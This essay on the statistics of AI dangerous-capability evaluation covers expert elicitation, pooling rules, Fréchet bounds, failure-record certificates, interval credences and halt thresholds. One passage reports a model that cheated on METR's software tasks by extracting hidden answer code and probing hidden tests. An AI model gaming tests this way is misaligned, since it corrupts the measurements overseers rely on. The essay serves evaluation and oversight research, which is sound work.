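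Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, though with high uncertainty. Their agreement gives some support to the arithmetic and the assumptions, but there is no record of outcomes to check the 0.6% against. The figure's reliability therefore depends largely on the experts, and researchers have developed several methods for questioning experts and combining their answers.

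### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts first give estimates and written reasons independently. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments, and the experts revise their answers, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

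The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a shorter version. The experts study the question and make a first estimate, discuss it, and then make a second estimate privately. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they do not have to agree, because an analyst combines their final answers mathematically. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within the range.

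Neither procedure checks whether an expert is good at estimating. Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, adds this check. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analyst does or soon will. For each quantity, the experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the two scores that the analyst calculates from the calibration questions.

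The first score is statistical accuracy. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside them. If four do, her accuracy score is roughly 1%, the probability that an accurate expert would do at least that badly. The full calculation also checks how the true values fall around her medians. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ones.

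The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy score by their informativeness score, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. Suppose three experts have accuracy scores of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.001, and informativeness scores of 1, 2 and 3. The products are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.003. With an accuracy cut-off of 0.05, the third expert gets no weight and the other two get weights of two-thirds and one-third. An inaccurate expert can gain little weight by giving narrow ranges, because the best and worst accuracy scores in a real study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

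### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The simple alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes that comparison for reusing the questions that had set the weights and for scoring the combinations with the formula that had produced them.

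Colson and Cooke dealt with the first problem by setting the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and testing the combination on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. However, both tests still scored the results with the model's own formula, and the advantage came from narrower ranges. The average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. For a decision to halt AI training, where overconfidence could be very harmful, narrower ranges may not justify the lower accuracy.

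Other researchers' tests were less favourable to performance weights. The first found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Another team found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage when it expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests left out one question at a time, a method they say is biased against performance weights.

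There is stronger evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues created artificial panels by randomly reassigning the real experts' answers to imaginary experts. If experts differed only by luck, a real panel's average accuracy would exceed that of 95% of its artificial versions in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20. Many experts were also poor at the task. Only 133 of the 516 in these studies had an accuracy score above 5%.

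It is harder to identify the good experts from a few questions. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the psychologists Bolger and Rowe argue that ten calibration questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, analysts calculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the set.

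The cut-off seems to cause much of this instability. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions and judged them by a standard measure of forecasting error instead of the model's own formula. With an optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the combination did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the error by 13% to 19%. For a small panel, it therefore seems sensible to use calibration questions to give clearly poor experts less weight, but not to give one expert all the weight.

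### Combining different probabilities

Once the experts have weights, the analyst still has to choose a rule for combining their probabilities, which is called pooling. Suppose one expert has a credence of 0.99 that a system has the full capability, another has 0.30, and they have equal weights. A linear pool takes the average:

(0.99 + 0.30) / 2 ≈ 0.65

A logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1, and 0.30 is odds of about 0.43 to 1:

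√(99 × 0.43) ≈ 6.5, a credence of 0.87

The results differ because 0.99 is much more extreme as odds than as a probability. If the first expert moved to 0.9999, the linear pool would still give 0.65, but the logarithmic pool would give 0.98. An expert who claimed certainty would decide the logarithmic result alone. Logarithmic pooling is therefore risky when experts tend to be overconfident, as most experts in Cooke's studies were.

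The main advantage of logarithmic pooling is that new evidence has the same effect before and after pooling. Suppose the system passes another test with a likelihood ratio of 4. With logarithmic pooling, the credence is 0.96 whether the experts update before the analyst pools their credences or the analyst pools first and then updates. With linear pooling, it is 0.81 if the experts update first and 0.88 if the analyst pools first, so a body that used linear pooling would have to fix the order in advance.

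Both rules can produce overly cautious estimates when experts have separate evidence. If two experts start from 0.50 and each reaches 0.80 after seeing a different, independent test, the combined evidence supports 0.94, but both rules give 0.80. If the experts relied on the same test, 0.80 is right. The analyst therefore has to know what each expert's opinion was based on, which is partly why experts in Delphi and IDEA are asked to explain their estimates in writing.

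### Experts' estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used the IDEA protocol to convert results on Cybench exercises into a probability. They invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity, of whom 11 accepted and 7 completed the two-hour online workshop. The question concerned a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company and needs to develop and deploy malware. In an earlier study, professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

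The experts, working in two separate groups, saw five Cybench exercises of rising difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours to solve. For each exercise, they estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The researchers removed later answers from two people who had misunderstood the question, which left five estimates for each of the three hardest exercises.

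| Fastest human solution | Final estimates, group A | Final estimates, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise this as a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. But the 58% average for the hardest exercise does not reflect any expert's opinion. Group A thought many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought the exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. The groups disagreed about how well success on components predicts success on the whole task, and further Cybench results would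 not settle that disagreement.

The five estimates are also closer to two independent opinions than five, because members of a group could influence each other. On the 4-hour exercise, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55% after seeing two colleagues' higher estimates. The experts were not asked calibration questions, so an analyst has no record of their accuracy to help her choose between the groups. Some of the spread may also come from the wording of the question, since the experts asked how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once.

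SaferAI gave experts more time in its later study of ransomware attacks on small firms, which supplied the human estimates for one of its Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave up to 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revised them after a discussion led by experienced forecasters. The analysts weighted all nine experts equally.

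Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the test task got harder, their disagreement grew for quantities but not for probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. The finding is mildly encouraging for judging a capability, since an attack's success rate is a probability and the number of attackers is irrelevant.

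The study also tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. Some experts were apparently just as confident when their estimates were far from the average. Agreement with the group does not imply accuracy, which this study, too, had no calibration questions to measure.

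### Simulated experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with AI models that play different specialists. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the probabilities from five simulated experts were within 6% of the human estimates on average and differed by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. The simulated experts also sometimes expected, implausibly, that a model able to solve a harder task would be less useful to attackers than one that could solve only easier tasks.

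In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and had a panel of five simulated experts estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, estimates from the two most advanced models they used were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average. Estimates made without the names of the agents and the benchmark were much worse, so the panels relied heavily on prior information about particular models. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the agent being estimated was better than all the others. This case matters most for a trigger, because the system being assessed will often be the strongest yet.

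The panels were also overconfident, or at least poor at expressing doubt. Their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The five experts were not really independent either. When Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware study, two specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after exchanging arguments. The same specialist played by two different models still differed by 4.4 points. An analyst should count a panel run on one model as roughly one expert.

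Cooke's method can also set weights for AI models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that it gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it was not best on every measure. The benefit was clearest when the panel included unreliable models. Jackson and colleagues discuss the problem of circularity in using AI to judge whether AI is dangerous. The judges may have the same blind spots as the system under test.

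### Finding suitable calibration questions

Human experts need testing too, as their record on AI shows. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI specialists gave about a 9% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, gave about 2%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. One result is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks in the tournament.

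Raising every estimate to correct for this would be a mistake, because experts can underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate what people achieve with it. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks. A panel that will judge whether component abilities add up to a full capability needs calibration questions that test that same judgment.

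Evaluators could base such questions on harmless tasks. They could show the experts a system's results on each stage of a simulated attack and ask how many of 50 full attempts succeeded, or ask for the result of an unpublished trial with novices. Questions about hidden benchmark scores, like those in *Scalable Delphi*, are easier to produce in large numbers, but they mostly test whether an expert can predict one component result from others. The questions should cover different kinds of task and include systems stronger than any the experts have seen. The answers must stay secret until the experts have finished, so evaluators would need new questions each time.

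It would also help to ask experts for success rates instead of a credence that the capability exists. Suppose an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a system's success rate on the whole task are 4%, 25% and 60%. If having the capability means succeeding at least 10% of the time, her credence that the system has it must be between 0.50 and 0.95, and an analyst can fit a curve to her answers to get a single figure. Asking for success rates also allows the calibration questions to have the same form as the real one.

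An expert who does well on calibration questions about harmless tasks could still be wrong about a dangerous task, where the defenders are real and important details may be secret. But the questions can identify experts who are badly wrong even about harmless tasks. Neither of SaferAI's panels answered such questions.

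## Bounds on the probability when dependence is unknown

Fault trees, Bayesian networks and scorecards all need an assumption about how the stages of a task depend on each other, and evaluators often have no data on this. Even when the dependence is unknown, the success rates on the separate stages limit the success rate for the whole task. These limits can be wide, but they show how much of a precise estimate comes from the test results and how much from the assumptions.

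### The Fréchet bounds

Suppose the system in the five-stage example faces 100 targets, and its true success rates match the measured ones. It gets past stage C on 60 targets, so it can complete the whole task on at most 60.

An AI system tested on 100 targets fails on 10 at stage A, 20 at B, 40 at C, 25 at D and 5 at E, which makes 100 failures. If every failure falls on a different target, the system fails at one stage on every target and never completes the task. If the failures at the other stages all fall on the 40 targets where it fails at C, it completes the task on the remaining 60. The whole-task success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.60.

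For n stages with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if this is negative

The lower bound holds because the share of targets with at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the failure rates. The share with no failures is therefore at least 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)], which simplifies to the expression above.

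These limits are now called the Fréchet bounds. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reports that George Boole knew at least the rule for AND in 1854. In 1935 Maurice Fréchet proved that these are the narrowest possible bounds without some information about dependence.

For alternative routes, the probability that at least one works is between the best route's success rate and the sum of all the routes' rates, capped at 1. Adding the second route past stage C, which works on 50% of targets, would put that stage's rate between 0.60 and 1. The upper bound for the whole task would rise to 0.75, the rate at stage D, and the lower bound would stay at 0.

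The lower bound is useful only when the system rarely fails at any stage. In a five-stage task, a system needs a success rate of 82% at each stage to guarantee a whole-task success rate of 10%, compared with 63% if the stages are independent. For a chain of 32 steps, like AISI's simulated attack, the lower bound is zero unless the average success rate per step is above about 97%.

### Where the near-certainty comes from

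Earlier, the assessor assumed that the stages were independent and that, before testing, every success rate was equally likely at each stage. She reached a credence above 0.99 that the whole-task rate exceeds 10%. After 18 successes in 20 attempts at stage A, her average estimate for that stage is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.86. Multiplying the five stage averages gives 0.26, a little below the 0.31 obtained by multiplying the observed success rates, because her starting assumption pulls each estimate towards 0.50.

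Her estimate has a standard deviation of 0.07, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is between about 0.14 and 0.41, so the whole range is above 0.10.

The assessor's near-certainty depends on the independence assumption. Suppose the evaluators had tested 20,000 targets at each stage and found the same five rates. The standard deviation would shrink to about 0.003, and she would be practically certain that the rate was close to 0.31. But the Fréchet bounds would still be 0 and 0.60, because testing each stage separately doesn't show whether failures at different stages fall on the same targets.

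| Assumptions about the five stages | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| Independent, with exactly the measured rates | 0.31 |
| Independent, allowing for sampling error | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| Success at one stage never makes later success less likely, with exactly the measured rates | 0.31 to 0.60 |
| Any dependence, with exactly the measured rates | 0 to 0.60 |
| Any dependence, allowing for sampling error | 0 to 0.81 |

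The last upper limit is 0.81 because 12 successes in 20 at stage C are compatible with a true rate that high. Every row also relies on the transport assumption.

The bottom of the range is possible but would require an unusual pattern of failures. For the whole-task rate to be below 10%, the 100 failures would have to fall on more than 90 of the 100 targets, so the system could fail at two stages on hardly any target. If the stages were independent, the failures would fall on about 69 targets.

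### Evidence that would narrow the range

Knowing the direction of the dependence can be enough to narrow the bounds. Ferson and colleagues show that if two events can only be positively dependent, the probability of both is at least the product of their individual probabilities. The same holds for a longer chain if passing the earlier stages never makes passing the next one less likely. In the five-stage example, this assumption would raise the lower bound from 0 to 0.31, well above the 10% minimum.

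Success at different stages may be positively or negatively dependent, so evaluators should look for evidence before relying on either direction. Positive dependence is plausible because an owner who is careless about security at one stage may be careless at others. The dependence would be negative if an owner with a small security budget guarded one stage well and neglected the others, or if a system used most of its tokens early and had fewer left for later stages.

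Evaluators can get this evidence by testing adjacent stages together. Suppose the system passes A and B together on 15 of 20 targets, and C and D together on 10 of 20. The evaluators now have three rates instead of five: 0.75 for A and B, 0.50 for C and D, and 0.95 for E. The lower bound becomes 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.20, and the upper bound becomes 0.50.

Sampling error is a bigger problem for this lower bound because it accumulates across the three rates. With 20 targets per test, the typical error in the bound is about 0.16. The evaluators would need nearly 200 targets per test to be reasonably sure that the bound was above 10%.

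Evaluators can use fewer resources by testing all five stages on the same 20 targets, still starting each stage from a prepared state, and counting the targets on which the system passed every stage. If there are 7, the estimated rate is 35%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 59%. The whole interval is above the minimum, and the evaluators don't have to assume independence between stages or let the system run the full task.

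This design captures dependence caused by the targets, such as careless owners. It cannot capture effects that carry over from one stage to the next, such as misleading notes or an alarm the system triggered earlier. Testing adjacent stages in a single run captures those effects, so evaluators could use both methods.

### What a record of failures can show

Bounds are also useful when a system never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators can find the highest rate at which such a record would still occur 2.5% of the time:

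upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

Twenty failures in 20 attempts give an upper limit of about 17%, and 36 failures bring it just below 10%.

A system cannot complete a task more often than it passes any stage that the task requires. Thirty-six failures at one unavoidable stage would be enough to put the whole-task rate below 10%, whatever happens at the other stages. This bound holds only if the stage is unavoidable, the evaluators elicited the system's best performance, and the starting state they prepared was no harder than those the system would meet in real use.

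The method is much weaker when the failures are spread across stages. In DeepMind's test of early Gemini models, each model failed ten times at each of four milestones. If nothing is known about dependence, those forty failures limit the success rate on the whole task to 8.8%, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 0.025. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give the same limit. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out, testing the stages separately then has no statistical advantage over testing the whole task.

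If the milestones are independent, the highest whole-task rate compatible with the record is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. That is nearly 1,500 times lower than the limit without the independence assumption.

### From one attempt to many

A real attacker can try many times, so a limit on the chance of success in a single attempt is not enough to judge the danger. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, the October 2026 paper by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, calculates how many attempts a record of failures can cover, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The goal is to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the system has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within that many attempts. The confidence level means that if the true chance were above 1%, evaluators using this procedure would wrongly issue the certificate less than 2.5% of the time.

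If every failure sends the system back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end at B − 3 points, and the probability that it ends at any given point is at most one in 16,600. The total stays below 1% as long as B − 3 is at most 166, so the certificate covers up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation extends this to 185.

If the system instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total. At a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore support a bound below 1% for at most ten attempts.

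The number of attempts covered also depends on how many milestones there are and how often the evaluators test each one.

| Record | Attempts covered if every failure resets progress | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 milestones, 10 failures each | 8 | 4 |
| 4 milestones, 5 failures each | 15 | 6 |
| 4 milestones, 10 failures each | 169 | 10 |
| 4 milestones, 20 failures each | 2,427 | 19 |
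| 4 milestones, 40 failures each | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 milestones, 10 failures each | 222,455 | 31 |

The column for kept progress is often more realistic for computer attacks, since a stolen password usually still works after the next step fails. The numbers of attempts in that column are small compared with how many an automated attacker could make. To show that a million attempts at four milestones have at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing them all, evaluators would need to observe about 1,200 failures if every failure resets progress and about 16 million if progress is kept.

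The last row of the table also shows how an evaluator could make a system look safer than it is. Adding two milestones with ten failures each raises the number of attempts covered from 169 to more than 222,000 if failures reset progress. An evaluator could get the same effect by splitting the same task into more milestones, as long as the new ones were still too hard for the system to pass. Most of the increase would come from multiplying more rates together.

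Many systems fall between the two extremes because they can save their progress at some points. Suppose a task has three milestones that the system must pass in a row without failing, then a save point, then one last milestone. A system that reaches the last milestone will almost certainly pass it given enough attempts, so failures recorded there provide little reassurance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when success is rare enough, the most efficient design divides nearly all the tests equally among the first three milestones.

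### What the certificate takes for granted

The certificate is valid only if there is no way to complete the task without passing every milestone in order. This condition often failed in Højmark and colleagues' harmless tasks. Failures must also erase exactly as much progress as the calculation assumes.

The most demanding condition is the transport assumption. At every point in a real campaign, whatever the system has done so far, its chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than its success rate in the evaluators' tests. This rules out learning from earlier failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the tests do not check this assumption.

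A hidden cause that affects every milestone invalidates the bound, just as it invalidates simple multiplication. Suppose that 8.8% of targets were undefended, and that the system always succeeded on those and always failed on the rest. There would still be a 2.5% chance that forty tests on separate targets all failed. The system would complete the task on 8.8% of targets in four attempts each, although the certificate allows at most 1% within 169 attempts.

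Evaluators cannot detect a hidden cause from a record of only failures, because the evidence for one is that successes cluster on the same targets. They could make the targets easier until the system sometimes succeeds, then check for clustering, but the pattern on easy targets might differ from the one on hard targets.

### The chance of missing a capability

Evaluators often have tests for several levels of danger and report the highest level a system reaches. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how far this result may fall below the system's true level. They place danger on a single scale and give each level a test sensitivity r, the rate at which the tests detect that a system has reached it. If r is constant between the threshold and the system's true level, the chance that every test above the threshold misses is:

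P(missed) = e^(−r × distance above the threshold)

With a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit, a system two units above the threshold has a 37% chance of going undetected. Raising the sensitivity to 2 reduces this to about 2%. Adding more tests below the threshold would not help, because they do not appear in the formula.

The model assumes that tests never overstate a system's level, which makes the highest detected level a lower bound. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity is hard to measure. If evaluators estimate it separately for each level, a shared cause of failure could make the formula too optimistic. For instance, if there is a 30% chance that poor elicitation makes every test fail, evaluators have at least a 30% chance of missing the capability, no matter how many tests they run.

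A single scale also fits component tests badly, because a system may be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at planning. The model is better suited to complete tasks of increasing difficulty.

### Sampling error, dependence and the choice of model

Evaluators can reduce sampling error by running more tests of the same kind, but they need tests that cover several stages on the same targets to learn about dependence. Neither kind of test corrects a wrong model, such as one that omits a route or uses a poor rule for what counts as a success. In the five-stage example, adding a second route past stage C raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.41, and further tests on the original route would not have revealed the difference.

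METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring rule can matter. METR used software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

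| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each interval mainly reflects sampling error under one rule and does not cover the disagreement between rules. The first interval ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. Running more tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to count cheating. Discarding the attempts also removed all the data for several long tasks, which helps explain why the second interval is so wide.

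How to score a stolen answer depends on the claim being tested. It is a failure if the claim is that a model can do long software projects honestly, but if the claim is about hacking, finding a way to steal the answer may be evidence of that skill. A trigger would need to state the scoring rule before the tests, because someone who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever rule gives the result they want.

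METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Giving a credence as an interval

If the evidence does not determine a single probability, an assessor can report an interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the idea with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. A credence of 0.50 in heads for both coins would not show this difference in evidence. An assessor can instead give 0.50 for the first and an interval of 0 to 1 for the second.

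Philosophers usually represent such a state of belief as a set of precise probability functions, and they update each function on new evidence by Bayes' theorem. The interval for a claim runs from the lowest probability that any of these functions gives it to the highest.

In the five-stage example, the assessor's overall credence of 0.71 combined a 0.6 chance that her assumptions hold with a guessed 0.3 chance that the system exceeds the minimum if they fail. If she has no basis for the 0.3, she can let it range from 0 to 1:

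lowest credence = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 0.59

highest credence = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.99

The interval from 0.59 to 0.99 shows how much the estimate of 0.71 depended on the guess. Intervals can also preserve disagreement between experts. For the hardest exercise in SaferAI's Cybench workshop, reporting the range of 38% to 75% would be more informative than reporting the average of 58%.

### Whether honest intervals are too wide to use

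The main practical objection is that wide intervals do not lead to a decision. If a body requires a credence of 0.75 before it acts, it cannot decide from an interval of 0.59 to 0.99 alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the interval describes the situation accurately, because the evidence does not settle the question. This is a good defence of intervals as a description of belief, but the body still needs a decision rule, such as which end of the interval to use.

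A wide interval can still show whether the probability is above a threshold. If success at one stage never makes later success less likely, the five-stage range is 0.31 to 0.60, which is too wide to predict how many targets the system would defeat but is entirely above a 10% threshold. When an interval includes the threshold, evaluators can work out which unknown makes it so wide and test that next. In the five-stage example, reusing the same targets could narrow the range from 0–0.60 to 0.15–0.59, even after allowing for sampling error.

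A second difficulty is that an assessor who starts from complete ignorance can never learn anything. If her credence runs from 0 to 1, it includes both certainty that the system lacks the capability and certainty that it has it. Evidence can't change either certainty, so the interval stays at 0 to 1. The statistician Peter Walley replied that such an interval is not useful in practice and that slightly narrower ones allow learning. For example, an interval of 0.05 to 0.50 becomes 0.32 to 0.90 after one test result with a likelihood ratio of 9, and 0.81 to 0.99 after a second independent one.

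New evidence can also widen an interval, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose an assessor has no idea whether a claim is true. Someone who knows writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The assessor can't see which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Her credence in heads was 0.50 before she saw the result, and now it is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

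This looks absurd, because she seems to have learned nothing about the toss. Defenders of intervals reply that the result is now tied to a claim she knows nothing about, and that each committee member has updated correctly. A similar problem could arise in an evaluation if assessors learn that a system passed a test but have no idea whether the answers had leaked. They would do better to investigate whether there was a leak than to only report a wider interval.

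The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different objection, about sequences of decisions. Someone offers two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person whose credence in heads runs from 0 to 1 may see no reason to take either bet and so turn down a sure gain. Elga concluded that rational credences should be precise.

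Chandler disputes this conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. He and others point out that some decision rules for intervals do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this in a correction. Other philosophers object that Chandler's preferred rule has odd consequences elsewhere. A body that assesses one AI system after another has reason to choose a rule for the whole series of decisions in advance because, as the example shows, choices that each seem permissible can add up to a bad policy.

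## How much probability is enough, and who must prove it

A body with the power to halt AI training can make two mistakes. It can halt training when the system lacks the capability, at a cost C, or let training continue when the system has it, at a cost L. If its credence in the capability is p, the expected cost of each choice is:

halting: (1 − p) × C

continuing: p × L

Halting has the lower expected cost when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

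p > C / (C + L)

If missing a real capability is nine times as bad as halting needlessly, the body should halt at any credence above 0.10. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. Criminal courts treat convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91.

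### What the costs include

C and L measure how much worse each wrong decision is than the right one. Suppose the capability would cause 100 units of harm, and a halt would cause 10 whether or not it was needed. Then C is 10, L is 90, and the threshold is 0.10. If the halt would prevent only half of the capability's harm, perhaps because other developers would soon reach the same capability, L falls to 40 and the threshold rises to 0.20.

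L also depends on how likely anyone is to misuse the capability. In the earlier simplified risk scenario, the chance of misuse was 0.02 and the chance of harm after misuse was 0.1. With those probabilities, an attack that would do $10 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $20 billion once the capability exists. If a halt costs $10 billion, the threshold is 0.50, even though the attack would cost 1,000 times as much as the halt. Whoever sets the threshold for a capability trigger must therefore forecast misuse at least once, even if the inspectors who apply the threshold do not.

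The formula works only if C and L are in the same units, which is difficult when C includes delayed medical research and L includes deaths. Two people who agree about every test result could still choose thresholds of 0.01 and 0.50. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how to set thresholds for AI. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and that it should account for uncertainty, but they reached no consensus on how to justify any specific one.

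The rule also assumes that a single decision-maker bears all the consequences. A developer bears most of the cost of halting its own training, but much of the harm from a missed capability falls on other people. If L is nine times C and the developer bears only a tenth of L, its own threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.53. Most participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues saw conflicts of interest as a problem and did not want companies or governments to set thresholds alone.

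Governments can disagree for the same reason. Suppose three states would lose 60, 20 and 5 units from a needless halt, and 40, 80 and 95 from a missed capability. Their separate thresholds for halting are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, and adding up their losses gives a joint threshold of 0.28. Suppose also that all three assign the same probability to the capability. If a halt requires unanimity, it won't happen until that probability passes 0.60. If any one state can order a halt, a probability of 0.05 is enough. The voting rule can therefore matter more than the threshold written into the agreement.

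### The option to test first

The formula leaves out a third choice, which is to run another test. Suppose C is 1, L is 9 and the credence is 0.20. Halting immediately has an expected cost of 0.80, and continuing has an expected cost of 1.80. The body could first run a test that 80% of systems with the capability and 20% of those without it would pass, then halt only after a pass. It would halt needlessly in 16% of cases and miss the capability in 4%:

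0.16 × 1 + 0.04 × 9 = 0.52

Testing first avoids a loss equal to 28% of the loss from a needless halt, so it is worthwhile if the test and the delay together cause a smaller loss than that. This benefit disappears if the system can cause serious harm in the meantime. A temporary suspension during the test reduces this danger. It also causes a smaller loss than a lasting halt, so a lower credence that the system has the dangerous capability can justify it.

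### Proving presence and proving absence

When the evidence gives only an interval for the probability, the body must decide which end to compare with the threshold. If someone must prove that the capability is present, the body halts only when the lower end is above the threshold. If someone must prove that it is absent, the body halts unless the upper end is below the threshold. The table applies both rules to the five-stage example.

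| What the body knows | Threshold | Presence must be proved | Absence must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 0 to 0.60 (any dependence between stages) | Success rate of 0.10 | Continue | Halt |
| Success rate of 0.31 to 0.60 (no negative dependence) | Success rate of 0.10 | Halt | Halt |
| Credence of 0.59 to 0.99 | Credence of 0.50 | Halt | Halt |
| Credence of 0.59 to 0.99 | Credence of 0.75 | Continue | Halt |

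The rules lead to different decisions only when the interval includes the threshold, and then the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the evaluators know nothing about dependence between the tasks, the same five test results lead to opposite decisions under different rules.

The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer tries to find out what its system can do. If others must prove that the capability is present, the developer benefits from weak elicitation and small samples, because both keep the lower end of the probability interval down. If the developer must prove that the capability is absent, it has a reason to pay for good tests, because an untested system has an interval of 0 to 1 and cannot continue.

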